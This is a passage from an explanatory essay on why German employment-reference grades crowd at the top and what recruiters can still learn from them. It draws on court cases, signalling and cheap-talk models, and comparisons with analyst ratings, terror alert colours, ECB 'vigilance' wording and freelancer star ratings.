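Software is a less convincing explanation for the high grades, because Düwell and Dahl were already discussing the 86.6% in 2011, long before companies had today's AI tools. The share of companies with special programs for references later doubled, from 15% in 2015 to 30% in 2023, according to Haufe. In Bitkom's *Jedes siebte Unternehmen schreibt Arbeitszeugnisse mit KI* (2026), a representative survey of 602 companies by the German digital industry association, 14% reported using AI to write references and another 52% were interested. Programs that assemble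 a reference from ready-made sentences may also make references more alike without making them more positive. Döring warns that someone who combines such sentences without knowing the code can even accidentally write a negative assessment.

### What evidence would separate the causes?

The most useful evidence would be a large set of old references from company archives, which researchers could grade by the same method for each decade. Public knowledge would look like an important cause if grades rose soon after popular guides came out, and rose most among employees likely to have read them, but not if grades were already high in the 1950s.

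The Berlin rulings created a natural experiment. From March 2013 to November 2014, employers in Berlin and Brandenburg had reason to expect they would have to justify a 3, while employers elsewhere could rely on the old rule. If the burden of proof matters, 3s should have become rarer in those two states than in the rest of Germany, and then more common again after November 2014. The comparison works only if enough employers had heard of the rulings.

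Interim references could help measure the effect of settlements. An employer issues one while the job continues, for example because the employee's supervisor is leaving, so there is usually no dismissal to bargain over. If interim references have as many 2s and 1s as final ones, settlements probably aren't the main reason for the high grades. Researchers could also compare references with bonuses and internal appraisals of the same people, much as the federal judges suggested doing with the receptionist's bonus. That would show directly how many people got a better grade in their reference than their employer gave them internally.

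The closing line offers another test, because guides explain it just as they explain the satisfaction scale, but employees can't sue for a warmer one. Closing lines should be as uniformly positive as the grades if public knowledge is enough to make employers generous, and more varied if employers are generous because they fear lawsuits.

Some employees have sued for a better closing line anyway. The publisher IWW reports on a Mr K., whose reference gave him a high 3 and ended by saying only that he was leaving the company that day. He wanted it to say that the company was losing a consistently good performer and very much regretted this. He also objected to the words "we confirm to Mr K." before his grade, so he could evidently read more of the code than the satisfaction scale.

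### What do recruiters still learn from a reference?

Recruiters still read references. Personnel staff and managers in Haufe's survey ranked them second in importance for recruitment, behind the CV. But people who spend many hours writing references have a reason to believe they matter, and the ranking doesn't show which part of a reference recruiters use. A recruiter may ignore the grade and still want to know what someone did and for how long.

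Klaus Watzka asked in the title of a 2013 article whether references were more than a meaningless ritual. *Arbeitszeugnisse in Deutschland* (Grau and Watzka, 2016) separately examines how employers write references and how recruiters use them. This separation makes sense because recruiters can still use a carelessly written reference to decide whom to interview.

The best evidence that the grades still contain information comes from the FAU project. The researchers averaged the grades that two personnel experts had inferred from the same references, and found low to moderate correlations between these averages and several measures of performance. Averaging helps because one reader's mistakes partly cancel out the other's. The researchers concluded that recruiters can in principle use references to preselect applicants, but should get training or at least have two people read each one. The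 correlations are not impressive, but they contradict Düwell and Dahl's conclusion that references no longer reveal anything about ability.

Grades can also still carry some information when 86.6% of references are "good" or better, most of it in the rarer grades. If grades were honest, a recruiter who checked only whether a reference was at least "good" would get about 0.21 bits from one that was, because she expected it anyway, and about 2.9 bits from a lower grade. The average over all references would be 0.57 bits, compared with one bit if half of all employees got each result. Courtesy grades must make the real figures lower. The recruiter might recover a little by distinguishing 1s from 2s, provided that employers award them with some care.

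It is unclear whether recruiters now pay more attention to the closing line. Haufe compared whole documents, so its ranking can't answer this. A shift is plausible, because a recruiter who sees a "good" in nearly every reference has reason to look elsewhere for differences. But the grading of the closing line is public too. Döring gives the line its own scale, alongside those for performance and conduct, so an employee negotiating a settlement can also ask for the top closing line.

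The description of the job may be more reliable than any of the grades. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Urteil vom 27. April 2021* (2021), the case about the electrician's table of grades, the judges said that employers have very little discretion when they describe someone's tasks. The description must be complete and accurate enough to give an outsider a clear picture. The electrician's employer had failed at this too. For instance, it wrote that he worked "according to the respective instructions", so a reader couldn't tell whether he had followed detailed orders or only general guidelines.

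His reference also shows why plain grades are a poor replacement for the code. The employer had graded 16 aspects of his performance in a table, 13 as "satisfactory" and three as "good". Anyone could understand these grades without a guide, but they barely distinguished his strengths from his weaknesses. He asked for ordinary prose instead, preferably with a 2 but otherwise with a 3. The labour court in Herford wrote him a prose reference, the regional court in Hamm restored the table, and the Bundesarbeitsgericht rejected the table in April 2021.

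The judges insisted on prose whether or not recruiters still expect it, but prose helps only if the employer has something specific to say. *Grundlagen der Zeugniserstellung* mentions a doctor's reference whose assessment would have suited an accountant just as well. It also cites research which found that readers learn less from positive stock phrases than from lively descriptions, or even from negative stock phrases, which at least serve as a warning.

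## Why would common knowledge weaken a code, and why might it not?

The German evidence doesn't show how much of the crowding at the top of the satisfaction scale came from employees learning to read it. Philosophers and economists have instead worked out what should happen to a code once everyone understands it. One early answer is that the code should still work, because codes depend on shared understanding.

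In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis made common knowledge part of his definition of a convention. One of his examples is the signal Paul Revere arranged with the sexton of a Boston church at the start of the American Revolution. The sexton would hang one lantern in the steeple if the British came by land and two if they came by sea. The opposite rule would have worked just as well. Two lanterns meant "by sea" only because each man expected the other to follow the same rule and knew that the other expected it of him. By this definition, "to our full satisfaction" would be a worse signal if fewer people knew the scale, because a recruiter couldn't tell whether the writer meant a 3 or was sincerely delighted.

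The lantern example also shows how publicity might do harm. If British officers had learned the rule, Revere could still have read the signal correctly, but the sexton might not have dared to send it.

### How much can a biased writer convey?

Unlike Revere and the sexton, who wanted the same thing, a manager and a recruiter usually want slightly different things. Economists study this situation as "cheap talk", in which sending a message carries no direct penalty and nobody can verify it. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, but one whose interests are exactly opposed can't credibly reveal anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out the cases in between.

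In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. For references, suppose a manager knows exactly how good an employee is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The recruiter wants to estimate this value as accurately as she can. The manager wants her estimate to be 0.1 too high, and the further it is from that target in either direction, the less he likes it.

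He can't simply report a number. If the recruiter believed him, he would write 0.6 for an employee at 0.5. She would learn to subtract 0.1, so he would start adding 0.2, and so on. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth falls into. With a bias of 0.1, there can be at most two ranges, which meet at 0.3. The recruiter then estimates the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for the lower label and 0.65 for the upper one.

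The manager has no reason to lie with either label. For an employee at 0.25, he would like an estimate of 0.35. The lower label misses that by 0.20 and the upper one by 0.30, so he honestly chooses the lower. For an employee at 0.35, the distances are reversed and he chooses the upper. The labels work because they are so coarse that exaggerating would overshoot the estimate he wants.

A smaller bias allows more labels. In this example, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, a rule that Kartik (2008) restates in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*.

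| Manager's bias | Most labels that can work | Share of employees with the top label | Information in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 0.10 | 2 | 70% | 0.88 bits |
| 0.05 | 3 | 53% | 1.40 bits |
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% | 2.55 bits |

Everyone in this model knows what the labels mean and how biased the manager is. A manager with a bias of 0.1 gives 70% of employees the top label even though the code was never secret. This resembles the compression in German references, so compression alone doesn't show that a secret code has leaked. If employees learned the code and the manager's wishes stayed the same, the recruiter would lose nothing.

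The table gives the best case. There is always another stable outcome in which the manager writes whatever he likes and the recruiter ignores it. But Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides would choose the outcome with the most labels if they had to decide before the manager learned the truth.

The theory has held up fairly well. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the original proof but confirmed the theorem. In laboratory experiments, Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that less information got through when the two players' interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but that senders still revealed more than it predicts. Managers may also be more candid than a model of pure self-interest implies, so the table's figures are a better guide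 to the direction of the effect than to its size.

### What changes when the employee can read the reference?

A German reference has at least two readers, while Crawford and Sobel's manager has only one. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that adding a reader can change what a writer can credibly say to the first one.

Their model has two possible facts, which here are that the employee is strong or that the employee is weak. For each audience and each fact, the writer gains or loses something if that audience learns the truth instead of believing the opposite. Here are some invented numbers for a manager who prefers recruiters to know the truth but wants to avoid a dispute with a weak employee.

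| The employee is | Manager's gain if the recruiter learns the truth | Manager's gain if the employee reads the true verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Weak | +2 | −5 | −3 |

If only the recruiter understands the code, the manager considers only the first column of numbers. Both numbers there are positive, so he tells the truth and the recruiter can believe him. Once the employee understands the code too, the manager considers the total. Honesty about a weak employee would now leave him 3 worse off, so he describes her as strong. The recruiter expects this and stops believing praise for anyone. Farrell and Gibbons call this "subversion", because the second audience has ruined communication with the first. One of their examples is a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if he knows the person it describes will read it.

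A secret code thus lets the manager tell the recruiter something privately in a document the employee can also read. Once she can decode it, the phrase still means the same thing to the recruiter, but the manager's incentives change, only because she can dispute a bad verdict. If a dispute reduced his payoff by 1 instead of 5, his total payoff from telling the truth about a weak employee would be +1, and he would keep doing so even though she could understand it.

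An employer changes what he writes only once he expects the employee to understand the verdict and object to it. This requires more than widespread knowledge of the scale, but less than full common knowledge.

#### Publicity can also make a writer more honest

Suppose a manager wants to get rid of a weak employee by praising her to other companies. Recruiters would have no reason to trust a private code from him. But false praise could hurt him if the employee can use it against him, as in the 1972 case about the missing stock. If that danger outweighs the benefit of her leaving, his public statements are more credible than his private ones, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call "discipline".

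They found that, with only two possible facts, a writer who would be honest with each audience separately would also be honest with both together. This doesn't always hold with more than two. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third type of sender and found cases in which private statements can be informative but no public statement is credible. References have five or six grades, so the two-fact result may be too optimistic for them.

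A code can also lose only part of its information. Farrell and Gibbons note that when there are three possible facts, a writer may reveal one but not distinguish between the other two. For example, an employer could keep identifying weak employees but use the same phrase for average and good ones. That seems closer to the German pattern than a complete loss of information.

References don't fit Farrell and Gibbons's model exactly. They assume that each audience responds to what it learns about the facts, but an employee may know that her work was average and still sue over the wording. The sender in their model also faces no penalty for a false message, while a German employer can be liable for false praise. Still, in the laboratory experiment reported in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that adding another audience changed communication between the sender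 and a receiver.

### Deniability

Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) explain in *The logic of indirect speech* why a hint can be useful even when both sides understand it. This may help explain why an employer would have used coded criticism even if the employee had some chance of working it out.

They begin with a driver who considers bribing a police officer. Suppose the ticket costs $200, the bribe $50 and an arrest for bribery $5,000, and half of all officers are honest. A driver who says nothing pays $200. If he openly offers money, his expected cost is $2,525, because he gets arrested half the time. But he could also ask whether they might "take care of it here". A corrupt officer takes the hint and the $50. An honest one may understand the hint too, but can't prove it in court, so he just writes the ticket. Hinting therefore has an expected cost of $125.

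The hint works because honest officers need stronger evidence before making an arrest than corrupt ones do before accepting a bribe. If honest officers arrested drivers for hinting as readily as corrupt ones accepted the hint, vagueness would have no advantage. The driver should then stay silent or, if fewer than about 3% of officers were honest, offer the money openly.

Like the corrupt officer, a recruiter who reads a coded criticism can act on a hint, but an employee who wants to sue needs proof. The Bundesarbeitsgericht removed much of this difference for the satisfaction scale by treating its phrases as grades, because an employer can hardly tell a judge that "to our satisfaction" was meant as high praise. But the man who challenged the supposed code "come to know" in 2011 couldn't show that employers used it as criticism, so an employer who did mean it that way could still deny it.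 A court ruling may therefore do more than popular guides to end deniability.

In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker argue that speakers seek deniability when they don't know whether a listener will be cooperative or antagonistic. Employers are often in this position because most employees accept their references but a few go to court.

Pinker and colleagues also discuss cases with no fine or lawsuit to fear. In their example, Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines. Both understand what he was asking, but Sally can think that Harry believes she missed the point, and Harry can think that she believes he missed her refusal. Because they lack common knowledge, they can carry on as friends, which would have been much harder after an explicit proposition. Similarly, an employee may recognise a 4 in her reference and still part from her employer on civil terms,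 as long as neither has to acknowledge what it means. The three researchers proposed this part of the theory as a set of hypotheses to test, not as an established finding.

When a phrase loses its deniability, the employer loses his safest way of criticising an employee, but the phrase itself is no less informative. He can then criticise her openly or stop criticising her, and the recruiter loses information only if the employer stops.

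Some uncertainty about a message can even help. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura added occasional transmission errors to Crawford and Sobel's model and showed that, for almost every level of bias, a small amount of error can make both sides better off. Clearer language therefore isn't always better when interests conflict, but the result is about random errors, so it doesn't directly support a secret code.

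### Can readers subtract the exaggeration?

Exaggeration by writers is hard to explain with cheap-talk models. If everyone knows the code, "good" could mean average work from the start, and nobody would have a reason to use ever warmer words. Exaggeration makes more sense if some readers take the words literally or if writers dislike telling large lies.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, studied literal readers on a scale with no upper limit. Suppose a manager writes to many recruiters and wants their average estimate to be one point above the truth. If half of them believe whatever he writes, he overstates by two points. Those readers overestimate by two, while the others subtract two and get the right answer, so the average error is the one point he wanted. In general, his overstatement equals the error he wants divided by the share of literal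 readers.

If only one recruiter in ten took the writer literally, he would overstate by ten points. The language therefore becomes more inflated as more readers learn the code. Informed recruiters lose nothing, because they know how much to subtract, but the few who still read it literally are badly misled. An observer who tracked only the average grade would think the code was collapsing, although most recruiters were learning as much from it as ever.

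Readers can subtract a writer's exaggeration only if they know how biased the writer is. Kartik and colleagues contrast their result with a model by the economists Morgan and Stocken, in which the writer may be biased or unbiased and the reader can't tell which. In that model, the writer can't fully reveal what he knows, even on a scale with no top. This is a serious problem for references because a recruiter reads letters from many companies and rarely knows how generous each one is. She can subtract an average amount of exaggeration, but then she is too harsh on people with strict employers and too kind to people with generous ones.

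#### What happens at the top of the scale

Subtraction also fails if the scale has a top. Kartik's 2008 paper uses the same scale from 0 to 1 as before but gives exaggeration a downside, which could be a penalty, the effort of faking evidence or discomfort at lying. A manager who wants to distinguish one employee from slightly worse ones must make a higher claim for her. Since he is already exaggerating for the others, his claims are all too high, and they reach 1 before the employees' true quality does. Everyone above that point has to share the highest claim.

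How many people share it depends on how much lying bothers the manager. Suppose the bias is again 0.1, and overstating by some amount bothers him as much as an equally large error in the recruiter's estimate. In the solution to Kartik's equations, he then writes about 0.6 for an employee at 0.5, and an informed recruiter can recover the exact value for anyone below about 0.86. The top 14% are indistinguishable. If lying bothers him only a quarter as much, he writes about 0.85 for the same employee, and the top 38% are indistinguishable. If lying hardly bothers him at all, the ranges are those of cheap talk, with 70% of employees in the upper one.

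The Bundesarbeitsgericht found no grade above "fullest", so the satisfaction scale has a top. "Fullest" may have started as an attempt to add a higher grade, which would explain the odd word. The bounded-scale result therefore plausibly explains the crowding at the upper end, even if the code was never secret.

The model also predicts that the highest grade will lose information first, while lower grades stay precise. A 1 would become nearly useless for identifying outstanding people, but a recruiter could still distinguish a 3 from a 4. The 86.6% figure can't test this, because it combines 1s with 2s. If most of those references were 2s, and employers reserved 1s for their best people, the model would fit badly.

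Kartik found one way for writers to preserve some distinctions at the top. When lying has little downside, they may all make the same highest claim but phrase it differently, and readers may learn that one version is better than another. Something similar could happen if two employees both get "always to our fullest satisfaction" but only one gets a warm closing line. The distinction would last only until employees demanded the better version too.

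### Graders whose standards nobody can see

In *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (2005), Chan, Li and Suen explain inflated grades without assuming that anyone misunderstands them. In their example, a school gives its students As and Bs. Employers can count the As but don't know how many students deserved one.

Suppose 60% of students are good in a strong year and 40% in a weak year, and three years in ten are strong. The school cares four times as much about a good student's pay as about a mediocre one's. In a strong year it gives As to the good 60%. In a weak year it can honestly give As to the good 40%, or give them to 60% and hope employers think the year was strong. Inflating grades helps the mediocre students who get an A but lowers the pay of the good ones, because employers trust an A less.

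The school inflates just often enough for these effects to balance. With *π* as the chance of a strong year, *F* and *U* as the shares of good students in strong and weak years, and *R* as the extra weight on good students, the chance that it inflates in a weak year is

*p* = [*π* / (1 − *π*)] × [*F* / *U*] × [1 / (*R* − 1)],

or 1 if this comes out higher than 1. With the numbers above, the school inflates in about 21% of weak years. An employer who sees that 60% of students got an A concludes that there is a two-thirds chance of a strong year, and that a student with an A is good with a probability of 89%. If the school always graded honestly, this would be 100%.

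Employers aren't fooled on average, and the school would be better off if it could commit to honest grading. It can't, because each year it is tempted to help a few more mediocre students. In the 2007 published version, Chan and colleagues add that grade inflation makes it harder to match people to the right jobs.

Two models make opposite predictions about readers who take claims literally. In Chan and colleagues' model, a school inflates grades more often when more employers are literal readers, because it can exaggerate by only one fixed amount and gullible employers make doing so more worthwhile. In Kartik and colleagues' model, the writer chooses how much to exaggerate and needs to exaggerate less when more readers believe him. German references have fixed steps, so they may be closer to the school's grades. If so, teaching recruiters to read the code would make the employers who write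 references less generous, but theory alone can't settle this.

The comparison between schools and employers is weak because a recruiter almost never sees a company's other references, so she can't count how many 1s and 2s it gives. When Chan and colleagues allowed for employers who don't see the distribution of grades, the school in their model inflated grades less often, because fewer employers took a large number of As as good news. The model may therefore explain less about references than the paper's title suggests.

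A related argument seems to fit references better. *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation* (Yang and Yip, 2003) treats inflation as a free-rider problem, in which a university that gives weak students good grades ignores how this lowers the average quality of everyone with good grades. German employers all share one scale, so a company that gives an average employee a "good" makes the phrase very slightly less useful for everyone, but is barely affected itself. Thousands of companies can do this even if none of them wants the phrase to become less useful.

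Chan and colleagues also show that a school inflates grades less if employers can later identify the mediocre students who received inflated ones. They suggest that this is why grades are usually stricter in the natural sciences, where competence is easier to test. A VoxEU article, drawing on work by the economists Boleslavsky and Cotton, argues that schools that are free to grade strategically may invest more in teaching, which can leave employers better off even though the grades are less accurate. A reference written after an employee has left seems unlikely to have this benefit.

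### The euphemism treadmill

Polite words can also lose their politeness in another way. People replace an unpleasant word with a politer one, the new word takes on the feelings attached to the thing it names, and people then need another replacement. Steven Pinker, who co-developed the bribery model, had earlier called this the "euphemism treadmill". In English, "toilet" was once a polite term, and "bathroom" and "restroom" followed.

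This changes a word's tone but needn't affect its information. Someone who asks for the restroom still gets directions to the right place. Likewise, "to our satisfaction" may have sounded kind to an employee who had never seen a guide and insulting to one who had, but a recruiter reads it as a 4 in both cases.

The treadmill can still contribute to a loss of signal. Suppose employers find "to our satisfaction" too harsh and begin to write "to our full satisfaction" for the same quality of work. If they all switch at once and recruiters know it, the ranking survives, but it blurs if only some of them switch. If they all keep switching to warmer phrases, there is eventually no higher phrase for the best workers, and the bounded-scale problem returns. On an open-ended scale, employers could keep inventing warmer phrases and recruiters could keep up with them.

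### When does each model predict a loss?

Each of these accounts requires some condition beyond everyone knowing what a code means for the code to lose information. These conditions would leave different evidence in German references.

| Account | When readers lose information | What this would look like in references |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | They no longer share an understanding of the words | Recruiters disagree about which grade a phrase stands for |
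| Crawford and Sobel | The writer's and reader's interests move further apart | Employers use fewer distinct grades, whether or not employees can read them |
| Farrell and Gibbons | A new reader can punish honesty, and this outweighs the writer's reasons for it | Criticism disappears where employees can dispute it and survives where they can't |
| Pinker and colleagues | The writer loses deniability and chooses silence over open criticism | A coded criticism becomes rarer after a court recognises it |
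| Kartik and colleagues | Readers can't tell how much to subtract, although the scale has no top | The same phrase means different things from strict and generous employers |
| Kartik | Exaggerated claims reach the top of the scale | 1s become uninformative while lower grades remain precise |
| Chan and colleagues | They can't separate good candidates from lenient grading | A "good" says more about someone if the recruiter knows the company's standards |
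| Yang and Yip | Each writer ignores the damage to a shared scale | Grades rise even at companies that have never faced a dispute |
| Euphemism treadmill | Writers change phrases at different times or run out of warmer ones | Old and new meanings of a phrase circulate together |

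## What happened to other rating vocabularies once their readers could decode them?

Nobody has counted German reference grades decade by decade, so we can't use them to tell which of these models is most accurate. Better records exist for four other vocabularies: stockbrokers' recommendations, the colours of the US terror alert, the European Central Bank's word "vigilance" and the star ratings of online marketplaces. Outsiders learned to read all four. "Vigilance" still seems to have stayed informative, while the other three lost information in different ways.

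### When "hold" meant "sell"

In the 1990s, analysts at most brokerage firms advised investors by rating shares "strong buy", "buy", "hold", "sell" or "strong sell". Many of these firms also earned fees from the companies they rated, for example by handling a sale of new shares, so they could lose a client by giving it a harsh rating. An investor who knew this could read "hold", literally advice to keep a share, as a polite "sell".

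*Buys, holds, and sells* (Barber, Trueman and colleagues, 2006) collected about 438,000 stock recommendations that 463 firms issued between January 1996 and June 2003. At their peak, buys made up 74% of recommendations, while sells made up 2%, according to a University of Michigan press release, *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004). The large banks that regulators later punished for biased research gave only slightly more buys than other firms, so open criticism was rare across the industry.

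In 2002 the brokers' self-regulator, NASD, introduced Rule 2711, which required every research report to show what percentage of the firm's recommendations were buys, holds and sells. The share of buys had already fallen by 14 percentage points in the two years before this requirement took effect, and it fell by another 15 in the six months after. Reuven Lehavy, one of the researchers, thought that a weak economy and falling share prices probably explained part of the decline and that the rule also played an important role.

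In the more recent *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, Butters (2026) counted 12,840 ratings of large US companies. The last column below shows the most information three labels in these proportions could carry if analysts assigned them without error.

| Date | Buy | Hold | Sell | Upper limit on information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000 | 74% | 24% | 2% | 0.93 bits |
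| Mid-2002, before the rule | 60% | 35% | 5% | 1.19 bits |
| End of 2002 | 45% | 41% | 14% | 1.44 bits |
| June 2003 | 42% | 41% | 17% | 1.49 bits |
| June 2026 | 59.4% | 35.7% | 4.9% | 1.19 bits |

The mix of ratings in 2026 was almost the same as just before the rule. The samples differ, because Butters counted only S&P 500 companies, which analysts may always have rated more favorably. But the share of buy ratings in that index was also close to its highest since at least 2010, so the effect of the rule may have worn off.

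Brokers' fees probably aren't the only reason for the high share. Cook explains in *Time to Move On* that Rule 2241, which replaced Rule 2711, bars firms from paying analysts for contributing to investment banking and bars bankers from reviewing analysts' drafts. Cook heads FINRA, which wrote the rule, so he has an interest in describing it as effective.

#### Who could read the code?

*Are small investors naive about incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) used New York Stock Exchange data to compare large trades, mostly by institutions, with small ones, mostly by individuals. Large traders bought after a "strong buy". According to an earlier version of the paper, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, they showed no unusual reaction to buy recommendations in general and sold after a "hold". Small traders followed the literal wording, buying after a "buy" and doing nothing after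 a "hold". They also trusted analysts with a business tie to the company as much as those without one, and lost money by trading this way.

*Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) is less pessimistic, concluding from share prices and trading volumes that the market as a whole recognised analysts' conflicts of interest and discounted their opinions properly, even during the bubble of the late 1990s. Prices can be about right overall while some investors still trade badly, but if the discount had been perfect, it is hard to see how small traders could have lost much by following analysts' advice.

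The 2002 rule let investors see how generous each firm was with its ratings, which German recruiters cannot do with reference writers. When the firms with the fewest buys upgraded a share to "buy", it then earned 0.5 percentage points a month more than shares upgraded by the firms with the most. Shares downgraded to "hold" or "sell" did worse when the downgrade came from a generous firm, by 0.46 points a month. LeCompte, in *Aggregate Analyst Sentiment in the Long Run*, notes that both gaps narrowed after 2002 and that trading costs might have used up the profit.

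Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* that recommendations became less informative overall after the new regulations, even though the labels were spread more evenly. Buys became rarer and more informative, while holds and sells became more common and less informative. Before the reforms, an analyst who wrote "hold" despite the pressure presumably had a strong reason. Afterwards, analysts used it for many ordinary shares too. Many firms also cut their scale from five ratings to three, which removed distinctions, and several reforms arrived together, so the net loss can't be attributed to the disclosure rule.

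*Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* describes how analysts later ranked shares within the crowded top category by labelling their favourites "top picks". These had greater investment value than ordinary buys, even though the companies were more likely to be investment-banking clients of the analyst's firm. Institutions could tell good top picks from bad ones, but individual investors couldn't.

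Brokers' ratings mainly suffered from compression. For professionals, "hold" also seems to have changed its meaning, although the trading data don't show when. The labels kept their order, since *Ratings Changes, Ratings Levels, and the Predictive Value of Analysts' Recommendations*, by Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, found that buys still earned higher returns than holds and sells among shares with the same change in rating.

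### The terror alert that never fell below yellow

From 2002 to 2011 the US government rated the danger of a terrorist attack with five colours: green, blue, yellow, orange and red. Yellow meant "elevated". The national level never dropped to green or blue, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Yellow therefore became the default, and anyone who followed the news could work out that "elevated" meant an ordinary day.

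Officials had good reason to leave it there. If they had lowered the level to green and an attack had followed, the public would have blamed them, whereas keeping it at yellow on a quiet day did them no harm. They leaned towards alarm, while brokers and German employers lean towards praise, but the result was again a scale with unused steps. The television show Saturday Night Live mocked the system while it was still new with a scale of five nearly identical shades of off-white, according to Security Debrief, a website on homeland security.

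In 2009 a Department of Homeland Security task force reviewed the terror alert system. It was led by Fran Townsend, a former adviser to President Bush, and William Webster, a former director of the FBI and CIA, and its 17 members included Democrats, Republicans, mayors, governors and police executives (Sullivan, 2009). They agreed that the public was at best indifferent to the alerts, and that at worst there was "a disturbing lack of public confidence", as quoted in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*.

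The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) lists the reviewers Webster and Townsend as the chair and a member of the council that received the report. Their ties to the department make their harsh verdict more believable, because they had little to gain from embarrassing it.

The reviewers of the US Homeland Security Advisory System still saw "enduring merit" in having an alert system. *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009), a library's summary, says they wanted three levels with clearer definitions. They also found that the system had no dedicated staff to run it in a crisis. In a passage reprinted by Security Debrief, they asked for criteria for issuing an alert and a procedure for applying them to new information. Without published criteria, citizens could not judge whether a yellow alert was correct.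 They could not judge it from events either, because attacks were rare and a day without one was consistent with any colour.

The range of colours in use narrowed, and the colours then came to matter less to the public. They may have kept more of their value for institutions, the other audience that the task force identified. Truthdig was scornful of the scale but thought it a handy way for the federal government to trigger certain procedures in police forces. The colours could also differ by sector. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) shows the country at yellow and the airlines at orange in November 2010, a few months before the department replaced the system.

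### "Vigilance"

Jean-Claude Trichet, president of the European Central Bank (ECB) from 2003 to 2011, explained interest rates at a regular press conference. Traders learned which of his words hinted at a rate rise by watching what happened after he used them. A column in the finance magazine Euromoney ranked these hints from strongest to weakest: "strong vigilance", "vigilance" and "continuing to monitor closely". In February 2007 Bloomberg News reported that Trichet had used "vigilant" to flag each of the six increases since late 2005.

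By 2011 newspapers were explaining the ECB's code words to their readers. After Trichet spoke of "strong vigilance" on 3 March, the Wall Street Journal published a chart matching the bank's phrases to later rate changes, and the Financial Times compared them to traffic lights, according to the blog post *ECB Code Words for Dummies* (2011). The bank raised rates in April, so the code evidently still worked after five years of being understood.

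Economists disagree about how much the bank's words added to what people could work out from economic data. De Haan and Sturm (2009) tested whether five measures of the president's opening statement improved on a Taylor rule, a formula that predicts a central bank's interest rate from inflation and economic output. The results suggest that the statements did help to predict the next decision, even when the test also included the rate at which banks lend to each other, which already reflects what traders expect.

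Two other papers are less favourable. *Does ECB Communication Help in Predicting Its Interest Rate Decisions?* reports that officials' statements were related to later decisions. But when tested on decisions they hadn't been fitted to, models using the statements did no better than models using economic data, and both reliably predicted only decisions to leave rates unchanged. According to *Is a word to the wise indeed enough?*, central bankers' comments mostly reflected recent economic data, and a Taylor rule beat models that used the comments alone.

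These two papers covered remarks by a range of officials, so they don't directly test a code word in the president's prepared statement. A word can also be useful even if it predicts decisions no better than a formula does. A trader who isn't sure which formula the bank follows, or how it interprets the latest figures, learns something from "vigilance" even if an economist could later derive the decision from the data.

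The word had only a weak effect on expected inflation. *The Importance of Being Vigilant* (2007) estimated investors' inflation expectations from the daily prices of inflation-indexed bonds. Stronger talk of vigilance went with lower expected inflation only in the second half of 2005, when a first rate rise was becoming likely, and the effect was small. The paper concludes that communication works only when it closely matches action. It tested whether the word calmed fears of inflation, which is harder than telling traders what to expect at next month's meeting. Euromoney judged that markets had anticipated the monthly decisions without serious surprises, but was less sure that they understood the bank's intentions more than a month or two ahead.

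"Vigilance" shows no clear sign of any of the four kinds of loss during these years. It also had an advantage over most ratings, such as an analyst's "buy", because Trichet and his colleagues set interest rates themselves and could make the hint come true.

### Stars that drifted upwards

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a marketplace where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) identifies the marketplace as oDesk. After each job, the employer could rate the worker from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which the researchers obtained data, including one for holiday homes.

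To check whether freelancers had simply improved, the researchers trained a program on early reviews to predict star ratings from employers' written comments, then applied it to later comments. For early 2016, the program predicted an average of 4.25 stars, up from 3.96 ten years earlier, but employers were giving 4.86. About two-thirds of the increase was therefore inflation. Training the program on a later period lowered the estimate to 57%. A simpler comparison also suggested inflation, as employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

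#### What employers said in private

The marketplace also asked employers for a private rating, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. About 15% said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the person again, yet fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% gave more than four stars in public. Almost no employers rated a worker well in private and badly in public. Over nine months the private scores fell while the public scores for the same jobs rose slightly, so growing satisfaction is unlikely to explain the rise.

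In March 2015 the marketplace started publishing each worker's average private score, updating it only after every five new ratings so that the worker couldn't tell who had given which score. The scores began to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. The gap between scores and comments grew by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, which is small, but it was still widening months later. This suggests that fear of angry workers wasn't the only reason employers had inflated their public ratings, because anonymity should then have kept them candid.

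Filippas and colleagues concluded that many employers inflate ratings to avoid damaging a worker's prospects. They acknowledge that workers may instead have begun telling employers how much the private scores now mattered. In either case, employers changed their behaviour once the ratings had consequences for workers.

The researchers suggest that as low ratings become rare, each one does more harm, which makes employers even more reluctant to give them. But in their basic model, a bad rating harms a worker less as more employers lie, because a good rating is then worth less. The harm from a bad rating grows only in an extended version, where employers always report disasters honestly and a low score gradually comes to mean a disaster.

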